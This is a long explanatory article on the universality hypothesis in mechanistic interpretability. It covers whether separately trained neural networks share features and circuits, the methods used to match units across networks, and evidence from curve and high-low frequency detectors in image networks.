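# The universality hypothesis: do separately trained neural networks learn the same features and circuits?

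## What does the universality hypothesis claim, and where did it come from?

The universality hypothesis is the claim that neural networks trained independently develop similar internal parts. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from the numbers inside it instead of only from its inputs and outputs. Two common examples are units that respond to curved lines, which appear in image networks of quite different designs, and induction heads, which appear in language models. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or piece of a word) and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next. If such parts recur across networks, a researcher who works out how one network functions also learns something about the others; otherwise, researchers have to study each new network mostly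 from scratch.

### Units, features and circuits

A neural network consists of layers of units, also called neurons, and each unit outputs one number, its activation, for each input. In a typical image network, a unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. For example, if a unit has two incoming weights, 2 and −1, and the previous layer's outputs are 3 and 4, the unit outputs 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. If those outputs are 1 and 4, the sum is −2 and the unit outputs 0. The first layer works on the raw input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and the last layer gives the answer, such as a score for each of a thousand kinds of object.

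Training starts from random weights. It then runs examples through the network and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating these steps many thousands of times. The random starting point is called the seed. Two runs with the same design and data but different seeds end with different weights. They are the simplest test case for universality because any differences between the finished networks come from chance.

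A feature is a property of the input that a unit responds to. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) give the standard example in *Zoom In*. In an early layer of the image network InceptionV1, they found a family of units that respond to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels. They call these units curve detectors, and each one responds to a different orientation. But features do not always correspond to single units. Another unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and no common property explains all three. Researchers therefore also look for features along directions, which are weighted combinations of the units in a layer. For example, half the activation of one unit plus half that of another may track the presence of a car better than either unit alone.

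A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. One layer of InceptionV1 contains a unit that responds to cars. Its incoming weights favour windows in the upper part of the patch of image that it covers and wheels in the lower part, so a person can read the weights as a rule: windows above wheels make a car. (In the next layer the network spreads the car feature over several units that mostly respond to dogs, which is one reason why directions matter.)

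A representation is the full pattern of a layer's activations over a set of inputs. For a layer of four units and a thousand photographs, that is a table of four thousand numbers. Two networks can have similar representations overall even if no unit in one exactly matches a unit in the other.

### Convergent learning

Researchers were asking this question before it was called the universality hypothesis. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) began from the observation that networks with different random starting weights often end up performing about equally well. These networks might have learned radically different features that work equally well, or their features might be largely the same, an outcome that Li and colleagues named convergent learning.

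They trained four networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. All four used the same slightly modified version of AlexNet, a well-known network design, and differed only in their random starting weights. They performed almost identically, classifying between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent of the test photographs correctly.

Unit 7 of one network can't be assumed to correspond to unit 7 of another, because the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. If two units are swapped along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network's output stays the same. Li and colleagues therefore tested whether they could reorder the units of one network so that each matched a unit in the other that responds to the same images. Where that failed, they tested whether a small group of units in one network served the same function as a small group in the other.

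Li and colleagues found that some features appeared reliably in several networks, while others appeared in only one. Small groups of units often represented the same information in two networks, even though the individual units divided it differently. The study compared only networks with the same design, trained on the same dataset, and left networks with other numbers of layers or other training data to future work.

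Their reasons for asking were largely practical. Engineers who train copies of a network on separate machines cannot simply average the weights periodically, but matching up the units first might help. If networks reached diverse solutions, on the other hand, combining several of them might give better performance than any one alone. Little in the paper depends on which answer is right, though much came to depend on it five years later.

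### The last of three speculative claims

Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, published *Zoom In* in the online journal Distill in March 2020. They urged researchers to treat individual units, and even individual weights, as worth thousands of hours of study, much as early microscopists treated cells. They also modeled the form of their argument on three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839: that the cell is the unit of structure in living things, that it exists both as a distinct entity and as a building block of organisms, and that cells form somewhat as crystals do. The third claim was "horribly wrong", as Olah and colleagues put it, but biologists still accept the first two.

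Olah and colleagues chose this model deliberately because they see value in stating a strong version of something one may believe, even at the risk of being wrong, as Schwann was about crystals. Their three claims are that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions, that weights connect features into circuits, and that "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." The last claim is the original wording of the universality hypothesis. It is third on the list, as Schwann's mistake was, but Olah and colleagues apply their warning to the whole list and call all three claims speculative.

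They also presented the claims as both empirical, about what neural networks are like, and normative, about how it is useful to understand them. Data from enough networks could refute the empirical claim, whereas the normative one fails only if research that follows it proves unproductive. A researcher might reasonably find it useful to look for common parts even in networks that share few of them.

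*Zoom In* argues for universality mostly on grounds of plausibility. Researchers widely accept that the first layer of an image network learns Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes at particular angles. If later layers also contain meaningful features, it argues, we should not be surprised if those recur across networks too, and if features recur in several layers, it would be natural for the connections between them to recur as well. Each step depends on the one before, so a reader who doubts that later layers contain meaningful features has no reason to accept the rest.

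Olah and colleagues found earlier comparison studies, including *Convergent Learning*, highly suggestive, but they did not rest their case on them because they worried that units could be correlated and still be different. For example, a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies would both respond to many of the same photographs. They proposed to get better evidence by characterising several features carefully, showing that the same features form in many models, then finding matching features over several layers and showing that the same pattern of weights connects them in each model. They had not done this, and they described the only evidence they could offer as "anecdotal". They had seen a couple of low-level features, including curve detectors, in several image networks. On that basis they suspected that the hypothesis was likely true, but they left open whether such low-level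 features are typical.

Olah and colleagues were clear that the answer matters a great deal for the shape of the field. If universality held in the strongest sense, one could imagine a "periodic table of visual features" that researchers would fill in once and then consult for each new model. If it was mostly false, they would have to pick a handful of models of particular importance to society "and hope they stop changing every year". Olah and colleagues compared this case to a biology in which each species' cells had their own unrelated organelles and proteins. People might still study the cells of a few important species, but hardly cells in general. There could also be intermediate cases, where some lessons carry over and others have to be learned again for each model. Circuits research would therefore survive in a much narrower form if universality failed, but they thought it could not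 survive if the claims about features and circuits failed.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a later survey, makes a much stronger claim than *Zoom In* about the hypothesis's importance. It calls the hypothesis a fundamental premise of the field and argues that without it efforts to understand large language models would be "practically doomed to failure", since every network could have its own procedure for the same task. That does not obviously follow, because someone could still work out the procedure for one network that matters enough. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, are more moderate. They argue that if the hypothesis holds, what researchers learn from small, easily studied models will transfer to the large ones that people use. If it fails, small models may still teach some general principles, but the effort should shift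 towards automated methods that work on the large models directly.

How much universality matters depends on what one wants from interpretability. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) considers the objection that the field aims to describe individual models, and so need not care whether its findings generalise. It replies that the field arguably does aim at general laws, and cites the search for "universal" circuits in *Zoom In* as a sign of this.

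### Strong and weak universality

The word "analogous" in the original claim can be read in many ways. Chughtai and colleagues narrowed it by splitting the hypothesis in two. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that there are underlying principles to discover, but that any given model implements them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

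Suppose that two image networks both recognise dogs' heads by handling different cases separately and then merging the results. Strong universality predicts that both will use the same cases, such as left-facing and right-facing heads, and detect them using the same snout and ear features with the same pattern of weights. If one network instead separates heads by the direction they face and the other by the shape of the ears, they share only a principle, which fits weak universality but not strong. *Zoom In* already called shared patterns at this more abstract level circuit motifs, and Olah and colleagues thought that studying motifs might matter more in the long run than studying individual circuits.

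If strong universality holds, a researcher who has taken apart one network knows which parts to expect in similar networks. If only weak universality holds, the researcher knows what kinds of parts to expect but still has to examine each network to find out which ones it has. Chughtai and colleagues concluded from experiments on small networks that learn an exact mathematical task that the evidence favours the weak form and counts against the strong one.

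The two terms have not kept these meanings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses "weak" for convergence in the algorithms or recurring patterns of computation that models carry out, even where their internal representations differ, and "strong" for convergence of the representations themselves towards a shared canonical form. This changes which form a given piece of evidence supports. The survey lists recurring features and circuits as support for the weak form, but in the vocabulary of *A Toy Model of Universality*, the same specific features recurring across similarly trained models would support the strong form. The survey also treats universality together with the Platonic representation hypothesis, a claim that whole representations approach a common form, so it groups evidence about units and circuits with evidence about entire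 layers.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a study of features in a language model, defines the strong and weak versions differently again. In its strong version, all models necessarily converge on certain fundamental computational building blocks. In its weak version, features depend on the task, the dataset and the architecture, and different models under the same constraints approach the same optimal solution and therefore have similar features. This weak version comes close to what Chughtai and colleagues call strong. A finding that two networks with different seeds learned the same features would therefore confirm "weak" universality under the 2026 paper's definition and "strong" universality under Chughtai and colleagues' definition.

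From here on both terms carry the meanings that Chughtai and colleagues gave them, including where a work under discussion uses them differently.

### How the networks may differ

Strong universality requires the features to be the same, but only among models trained in similar ways. The sentence in *Zoom In* sets a looser standard of similarity but applies it across models and tasks. Later summaries also differ in which networks they cover. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) defines universality as the recurrence of the same features and circuits across architectures, while *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* refers only to similar networks trained on similar data. One can accept either of these later claims and reject the other without contradiction.

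Claims of universality are clearer when they specify how the networks differ. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes differences in training settings, model size, architecture, and language or modality (the kind of input, such as text or images). Splitting training settings into seed and data, and adding task because the original claim mentions it, gives six dimensions.

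| Dimension | What differs between the networks | A comparison of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | The random starting point of training | The four ImageNet networks of Li and colleagues |
| Size | The number of units or layers within one design | Whether features of a small language model reappear in a larger one, a question raised by Wang and colleagues |
| Architecture | The arrangement of layers and connections | AlexNet beside InceptionV1, in the work of Olah and colleagues |
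| Training data | The examples the network learns from | Networks trained on Places365, a collection of scenes, beside networks trained on ImageNet, also from Olah and colleagues |
| Task | What training requires the network to do | Small networks that learn to combine elements of different mathematical groups, in the work of Chughtai and colleagues |
| Modality | The kind of input | An image network beside a language model |

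Olah and colleagues also speculated that universality might extend to brains. Neuroscientists believe that some animals' visual systems contain curve detectors too. Olah and colleagues would consider it extremely strong evidence for universality if researchers found an unknown feature in an artificial network and then discovered it in a living one.

In practice, the dimensions rarely vary one at a time. A network trained on Places365 learns to classify scenes, while one trained on ImageNet learns to classify objects, so the task changes along with the data. Architecture is even harder to isolate. Wang and colleagues compared a transformer, the usual design for language models, with a Mamba model, which carries information forward in a running internal state. Two such different designs can't be given the same starting weights, so any mismatch between them mixes the effects of architecture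 and chance. To account for this, Wang and colleagues also compared the transformer with a second transformer that differed only in its random seed, which changed both the starting weights and the order of the training data. They then measured how much less alike the transformer and the Mamba were than the two transformers. Without such a baseline, a study of two architectures can show little about the effect of architecture. *What, Where, and How* (2026), which examines how two models process programming languages, acknowledges that differences between its models could come from the training data, the course of training, the architecture or the starting weights, and that comparing only two models can't identify which.

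The same paper objects to the question "are circuits universal?" because it combines several questions. Two models may build circuits for the same concepts, yet process those concepts at different depths and assemble the circuits differently from layer to layer. The models it compared shared concepts but differed in the other two respects. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) makes the related complaint that universality might refer to similar features, similar roles for individual units, similar circuits or a shared algorithm, and that researchers rarely distinguish between these. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) grants that the hypothesis has been useful for organising research but finds that it "lacks operational specification", meaning that it provides no measurement that would settle whether two networks agree. That seems a fair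 criticism of the original wording, since *Zoom In* described what good evidence would look like but did not say how close a match has to be.

Because the hypothesis leaves so much unspecified, people have used it in different ways. It can describe an observed regularity, namely that independently trained networks share features and circuits, which researchers can test by comparing networks. It can also serve as a working assumption that lets researchers apply findings from one network to others they have not examined. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* uses it this way to extend findings from a public model to the private models of the AI company Anthropic. Finally, it can serve as a theory that influences what researchers look for when they compare networks, and therefore which results they find and report.

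## When do two networks have the same feature or circuit?

Reordering the units within a layer, along with their weights, leaves a network's output unchanged, so a dog detector that is unit 12 in one network could have any number in another. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, write such a reordering in symbols. Let W₁ be the table of weights going into a layer, b the constants that its units add to their sums, and W₂ the weights going out to the next layer. For any reordering P of the layer's units, one can make these replacements:

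W₁ → P W₁,  b → P b,  W₂ → W₂ Pᵀ

Reordering the units in a hidden layer doesn't change a network's output, as long as their incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights are reordered to match. A network with three hidden layers of 512 units therefore has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent versions, and only the random seed determines which one training reaches. The scale of a unit's activations can also be arbitrary. In a ReLU network, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged.

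Attention heads have the same problem. Trott points out in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that head 2 in a layer is no closer to head 1 than head 4 is. The layer number is meaningful because layers run in a fixed order, but knowing the layer still leaves many candidates. Researchers therefore have to decide what would make a part of one network the counterpart of a part of another.

### From correlated activity to matching weights

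The least demanding criterion in common use is correlated activity, which counts two units as corresponding if their activations rise and fall together over the same inputs. It takes little compute, even for millions of pairs, and can be applied without knowing what either unit responds to. But correlation depends on the choice of inputs as well as on the units. For example, the fur detector and dog-body detector that Olah and colleagues worried about would correlate strongly over any set of images in which most of the fur is on dogs.

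Controlled stimuli can separate a fur detector from a dog-body detector. A close-up of a fur coat should excite only the first, and a smooth plastic model of a dog only the second. Olah and colleagues ran tests of this kind on units within one network. They drew artificial curves with different orientations, curvatures and backgrounds, and found that each curve detector fired only for curves near its own orientation and did not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. To compare two networks, researchers could show both the same drawings and check whether their responses change in the same way. However, no set of drawings can cover every possible stimulus. A unit that responds to both cat faces and car fronts would pass as a cat detector if the test contained no cars, and Olah and colleagues accept that their own tests can't fully rule out a rare second cause of firing.

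Two units could also respond to the same things while the rest of each network uses them differently. To test for this, researchers alter a part and watch the output. They may set its activation to zero, which they call ablation, or replace it with the activation that a different input produces. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used replacement on six language models with the same architecture: OpenAI's GPT-2 small and five models that differ only in their seed. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The study looked for the smallest set of attention heads whose replacement switched the answer in more than a chosen share of cases. GPT-2 small needed three heads and each of the others two, although all six models answer at least 98.9 per cent of the sentences correctly.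 At a higher threshold of 95 per cent, the results also varied among the five seed models, some of which needed three heads.

Ablation can also show that matched units matter without showing that they do the same job. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, picked out units with closely correlated counterparts in other seeds of the same model. Ablating those units disturbed the model's predictions far more than ablating all the remaining ones. This is good evidence that the matched units matter, but the experiment measured only how much damage each group caused, not whether a unit and its counterpart caused the same damage. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue more generally that causal relevance differs from causal role. They add that later components partly compensate when a researcher removes an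 attention head, so the measured effect also depends on the rest of the network.

The strictest criterion is that the same weights connect matched features. In InceptionV1, the weights from an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation form a curve of positive values, while the weights from early detectors with the opposite orientation are negative. Finding the same pattern in a second network would be evidence that both networks build curve detectors in the same way. The fur and dog-body detectors would presumably fail this test even if they correlated perfectly, because the fur detector should draw on fine textures and the dog-body detector on legs and heads.

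A weight means little unless we know which units it connects, so comparing weights across networks usually requires matching the units of the previous layer first. The first layer is an exception because both networks receive the same pixels. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) avoids the problem by using networks with one hidden layer. The input features and output classes are the same for every seed, so the paper can match hidden units by their incoming and outgoing weights together. For deeper networks, Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best reordering of all layers at once is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently. They reorder one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, and repeat until the match stops improving.

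### Trott's five axes of correspondence

Circuits may also be alike in where they sit in the network or when they form during training. Sean Trott, a cognitive scientist, sets out five "axes of correspondence" in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. He took the idea from neuroscience, where researchers group cells by traits such as gene expression, connections and firing patterns, even though no two brains are identical. The example claims here illustrate his general templates using induction heads and are not findings.

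| Axis | What has to agree | Example of a claim about two models |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the part does | In both models, removing the induction heads makes the model worse at continuing a repeated sequence |
| Positional | Where it sits | Both models have their induction heads about halfway through the layers |
| Developmental | When it forms | Induction heads appear in both models after about 2 billion tokens of training |
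| Relational | How it interacts with other parts | In both models, induction heads sit in the layer immediately after heads that attend to the previous token |
| Configurational | Which weights it has | The weights of the induction heads fall in the same region of the space of possible weights |

Trott treats function as the minimal standard, and probably the only strictly necessary one, but he argues that the other four axes are still useful. A difference in when two circuits with the same function form is informative, particularly if it goes along with another difference, such as model size. Agreement on several axes also makes it more credible that two circuits are the same. That seems right as long as function is the main test, because position and timing are weak evidence by themselves. Unrelated heads can easily form in the same layer during the same stretch of training. Circuits can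 also match on one axis but not another. In Trott's experiment, heads that attend to the previous token formed at similar times across seeds but not reliably in the same layers. Trott knows of no study that has tested the configurational axis for induction heads.

### Matching units step by step

Most comparisons of individual units start from correlated activity and follow much the same procedure.

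1. Run both networks on the same n inputs and record every unit's activation on each, which gives a list of n numbers per unit.
2. For each pair of units, one from each network, compute the Pearson correlation between their lists a and b:

   r = Σ(aₖ − ā)(bₖ − b̄) / √( Σ(aₖ − ā)² × Σ(bₖ − b̄)² )

Here ā and b̄ are the averages of the two lists, and the sums run over the inputs. The result is 1 if the lists rise and fall in perfect proportion, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one falls in proportion as the other rises. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by ten doesn't change the result, so their arbitrary size doesn't matter.
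3. Put the correlations in a table with a row for each unit of the first network and a column for each unit of the second.
4. Pair the units by either taking the highest value in each row (the best match) or finding the one-to-one assignment with the highest total.

Matching each unit to its most correlated counterpart can give different pairs from a one-to-one assignment. Suppose that unit A1 correlates at 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 correlates at 0.85 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. The best match for both A1 and A2 is B1. A one-to-one assignment can't use B1 twice, so it pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65, because the alternative gives only 1.0. Finding the one-to-one assignment with the highest total is the linear assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm, among other methods, solves efficiently.

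Li and colleagues used both one-to-one and best matching and found that the two methods agreed for most units, especially those with high correlations. Where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. They suggest that networks may divide the same material among different numbers of units. If one network uses six units for human faces and the other uses five, a one-to-one assignment leaves the sixth with an almost unrelated partner and a low score, even though both networks represent faces. Best matching can make two networks look more alike than they are, because one unit in the second network can be the partner of many units in the first.

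Correlation can also miss nonlinear relationships. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the one-to-one matching with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the other's, whether or not the relationship is linear. Seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

Studies also differ in how many candidate units they search for a match. Li and colleagues compared units only within the same layer. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, searched every layer of the other model, which gives 98,304 candidates for each unit in the medium-sized version of GPT-2. A wider search can find a counterpart in a different layer, but it also makes chance matches more likely.

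### How good a match chance can produce

Suppose a researcher compares one unit with 3,072 unrelated units in another network over 1,000 independent inputs. Each correlation will be close to zero. According to *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017), the squared correlation of two independent, normally distributed variables follows a beta distribution. Its mean is 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs, so a typical chance correlation here is about 0.03.

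The best of 3,072 is considerably higher. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, worked out how the largest chance correlation among p unrelated candidates behaves. If the candidates are also independent of one another, n times its square behaves like the largest of p squared draws from a standard normal distribution. The largest of p such draws is roughly √(2 ln p), so the best chance correlation is about

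√(2 ln 3072) / √1000 ≈ 4.0 / 31.6 ≈ 0.13

This approximation is slightly too high, but the best match is still about four times as large as a typical chance correlation. The effect is much larger with few inputs. Fan and colleagues discuss a dataset with 47,292 measurements of gene activity from only 90 people, for which the same formula gives nearly 0.5.

A researcher can also get a null baseline by shuffling the order of the inputs for one network. This pairs each network's activations with the other's activations on unrelated photographs, so any remaining correlation is due to chance. The researcher has to repeat the whole search for best matches on the shuffled data, because the best of many pairs will beat the average shuffled pair even by chance. Fan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to statistical models, arguing that a fit is hard to call genuine if it is no better than the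 90th or 95th percentile of the best fits to unrelated data.

Chance matters less as the number of inputs grows. For the 100 million tokens that Gurnee and colleagues used, the formula gives about 0.0005, though the real figure must be higher because neighbouring tokens are far from independent. But a shuffled baseline is still too easy to beat, because two models given the same text both encode obvious properties, such as whether the current token is a comma. A unit in one model will therefore correlate to some extent with almost any mixture of units in the other.

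Gurnee and colleagues therefore used a rotated control. They multiplied the activations of each layer in the other model by a random matrix, which replaces every unit with a random mixture of all the units in its layer. The mixtures carry essentially the same information as the original units, but none of them is a unit that the model learned. Gurnee and colleagues define a unit's excess correlation as its best correlation with a real unit minus its best correlation with a mixture, averaged over the other models. If the two correlations averaged 0.8 and 0.35, the excess would be 0.45.

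A high excess suggests that both models learned that particular unit. A low excess doesn't show that the second model lacks the feature, because the feature may lie along a direction that doesn't match any single unit. Gurnee and colleagues count a unit as universal above a threshold of 0.5, but they say there is "no principled threshold". Nandan and colleagues tried three thresholds on the same five seeds of GPT-2 small. Late in training, the share of universal units was 11.33 per cent at 0.4, 5.71 per cent at 0.5 and 2.41 per cent at 0.6.

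These baselines guard against false matches. To test whether a method can find real matches, researchers can give it a network and a copy with its neurons shuffled. The weight-based procedure in *Deep Networks on Toroids* (2022) is almost certain to recover the perfect match in this test.

### One pair of models, several answers

Each criterion is a different hypothesis about what networks share, and a result from one doesn't carry over to the others. Hu and colleagues recommend treating even the choice between units, circuits and larger patterns as a hypothesis to test, because what stays the same across seeds may be at a different level from the one a researcher started with.

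One such level is the algorithm, meaning the steps of the computation regardless of which parts carry them out. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) introduces a test for whether two models share an algorithm that doesn't require identifying the algorithm first. Sun and Toneva make variants of each model by altering components that play no part in the task, then use a measure of similarity between whole layers to check whether one model's variants can be distinguished from the other model. A score near 1 means they can't be distinguished.

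To calibrate their test, Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first and two rely on counting. They then made 100 networks for each procedure, all at least 96 per cent accurate. The 600 networks give practically the same answers. On the test, the sorting procedures scored 0.43 on average when compared with one another and 0.01 when compared with the counting procedures.

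They also applied the test to the sentence-completion task that He and colleagues used. Models from Pythia, a family of open language models in many sizes, scored high with one another, as did the GPT-2 models, but the average score between the two families was only 0.13. By this standard, the Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters do the task in the same way. Earlier work that Sun and Toneva cite reached the same conclusion, but also found that larger models use more components. The two Pythia models therefore match if the criterion is a shared algorithm, but not if it is a one-to-one correspondence between the parts of their circuits.

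## Do image networks learn the same features?

Li and colleagues trained four image networks that differed only in their random seeds, so these networks should be among the most likely to share features. Each begins with five convolutional layers. A unit in a convolutional layer applies one small table of weights at every position in the image, so its output is a map of where its feature occurs. Li and colleagues recorded these maps for ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs and matched each unit with the most correlated unit in the same layer of another network. In the first layer, the correlations between matched units ranged from about 0.3 to close to 1. Deeper in the network, more and more units had no good match.

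| Convolutional layer | Units in the layer | Share of units with no counterpart above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

Chance contributes little to the matches, because with 50,000 photographs the best of 384 unrelated candidates would correlate at only about 0.015. But Li and colleagues did not subtract the kind of rotated baseline that Gurnee and colleagues later used, so a correlation of 0.5 may partly reflect properties that any two image networks encode, such as brightness.

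If a unit has no single counterpart in the other network, that network may lack the feature or may spread it over several units. To find out which, Li and colleagues predicted each unit's activation from a weighted sum of the units in the other network, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. The predictions were fairly good with an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second, so many of the unmatched units in these layers correspond to a small group of units in the other network. In layers 3 to 5 the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues could not say whether the networks had learned different things or the fitting had gone wrong.

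### Individual differences between seeds

Five years later, in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) compared deeper layers without matching units. They trained each of two network designs from ten random seeds to sort small photographs into ten categories. For each layer of each network, they measured the distance between the activations for every pair of 1,000 test photographs. Two networks agree if the same pairs of photographs are close together in both. Reordering the units doesn't change these distances, so a different unit order can't by itself explain a disagreement.

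Networks trained from different seeds agreed closely in the first layer. By the last layers, the variance shared by two networks' lists of distances (their squared correlation) had fallen to 44 per cent for one design and 71 per cent for the other, although all ten networks of each design were about equally accurate. Changing the seed made about as much difference as training on a separate set of photographs from the same categories. Mehrer and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten copies of AlexNet trained on ImageNet. In those networks, shared variance was lowest in the first layer after the convolutional layers, at 62 per cent, and rose to 84 per cent in the second-to-last layer.

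Most of the disagreement concerned individual photographs. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the activations for each of the ten categories, agreement in the 44 per cent design rose to 88 per cent. The networks arranged cats relative to ships in largely the same way, but differed much more in how they arranged one cat photograph relative to another. This makes sense, since training rewards separating the categories and places little constraint on the arrangement within each one. Agreement between seeds also fell during training as accuracy rose.

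The 44 per cent figure depends on how one measures distance, and it rises to 74 per cent with Euclidean distance. Two networks could also have the same features at different strengths, which would change the distances. So the study shows that deep layers vary considerably between seeds, but not that they contain different features.

### Curve detectors

Correlations and distances don't show what a shared unit detects. Olah and colleagues instead studied one family of units, curve detectors, in one network until they were confident of what it did. *Curve Detectors*, their longer study of that family, explains why they chose it. Curves are a modest step beyond the edge filters that nearly everyone accepts. They are also easy to draw artificially, and the units are only a few layers deep, so researchers can trace every connection back to the pixels. These properties make curve detectors useful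 for persuading sceptics that features exist, but a poor sample of features in general, because simple, early and obviously useful features are the most likely to recur.

The curve detectors in InceptionV1 respond to curved lines and to curved boundaries between regions. They respond a little more strongly if short lines cross the boundary at right angles, and they prefer the two sides of the curve to differ in colour. Olah and colleagues exclude units that use curves to detect something larger, such as a circle or a spiral, as well as units for straight lines and sharp corners. They offer seven lines of evidence that the remaining units really detect curves:

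1. If a computer adjusts an image step by step to make one of the units fire as strongly as possible, the result is a picture of curves.
2. The ImageNet photographs that excite a unit most contain curves at the expected orientation. Those that excite it moderately tend to contain imperfect curves or curves at a slightly different angle.
3. Artificial drawings of curves excite a unit only near its own orientation.
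4. If one rotates a photograph that excites a unit, the unit gradually stops firing and the detector for the next orientation starts.
5. The weights leading into a unit form a readable procedure for detecting curves.
6. The later units that draw on curve detectors respond to things that involve curves, such as circles, spirals and rounded surfaces, and they use the curve detectors in the way one would expect.
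7. A person who understands the procedure can set all the weights by hand and get units that behave much like the originals. *Curve Circuits* (2021) compares such hand-built units with the natural ones and finds similar responses over a range of curve sizes and orientations.

These arguments are convincing together because they would fail in different ways. For example, a unit that actually detected bottle rims might pass the second test, since the photographs would be full of curves. But it should fail the third, because a bare curve on a plain background isn't a bottle. The unit's weights would probably look different too.

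The procedure in the fifth argument starts from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. An early curve detector connects to a later one through a five-by-five table of weights, one for each nearby position. Because the positive weights between detectors of the same orientation lie along a curve, the later detector's sum is largest when many small pieces of curve line up into one long one. When the two detectors have slightly different orientations, the weights are often larger on the side where their curves line up better. The pattern of weights rotates with the later detector's orientation. Olah and colleagues admit that they don't understand the role of many smaller weights.

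The evidence from other networks is much weaker. *Zoom In* shows example units from AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, four well-known image networks of different designs. It also reports that a couple of low-level features appeared in InceptionV3, in models trained on the scene collection Places365, and in plain convolutional networks that Olah and colleagues trained themselves. They write that they found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they had "carefully examined", but they don't give the number of models. For the other networks, they report neither weights nor measured responses to artificial curves. This supports the claim that units resembling curve detectors recur across several designs, but it provides very little evidence about whether the circuit recurs.

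Even InceptionV1 had gaps in its family of curve-detecting units. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, which looks for features along directions in activation space instead of in single units, and found detectors for orientations that no unit covered. A researcher who searches a second network unit by unit could therefore miss a curve detector.

### High-low frequency detectors

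High-low frequency detectors were a surprise, unlike curve detectors, which neuroscientists already believed animals have. Researchers found fifteen of them in the early layers of InceptionV1. Each responds to fine, dense detail (high frequency) on one side and smooth, coarse pattern (low frequency) on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), which describes them in detail, says that nobody would have expected such a feature. In hindsight its use is fairly clear, because a sudden change in detail often marks the edge of an object. In a photograph of a hummingbird, for example, the tiny head feathers are sharp and the background is blurred. The units also fire where there is no such edge, such as between the brushed metal and the shiny screen of a music player.

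Like curve detectors, the fifteen units form a family that covers all orientations. They take input from two groups of units in the previous layer, one that responds to fine textures and one that responds to coarse textures. Neither group depends much on the texture's angle. Each detector has positive weights from the fine-texture group on one side and negative weights on the other, with the reverse for the coarse-texture group. In the next layer, the detectors mainly help to find boundaries. Of the twenty units they connect to most strongly in that layer, eight help detect some kind of boundary.

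The comparison with other networks went further than the one for curve detectors. Similar units appeared in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through the layers, and each network had its own family covering all orientations. A version of AlexNet trained on scenes had candidates for three orientations. The researchers also applied the same decomposition to the weights leading into the detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. In all three, they found one fine-texture group and one coarse-texture group with nearly opposite weights.

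This is close to the evidence that *Zoom In* had asked for, which was the same features in several networks joined by the same pattern of weights. But the researchers set the decomposition to return two groups, so the number of groups is not a finding, although nothing forced the groups to be fine and coarse texture. They also chose the units in the other networks for their resemblance to those in InceptionV1, and all the networks are convolutional. Still, this is evidence that, for this one feature, the circuit recurs as well as the unit.

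### A similar feature in the mouse brain

Olah and colleagues' test was whether a feature first discovered in an artificial network could then be found in an animal. Some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors might pass. The closest result so far is in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026), which followed a 2023 preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*.

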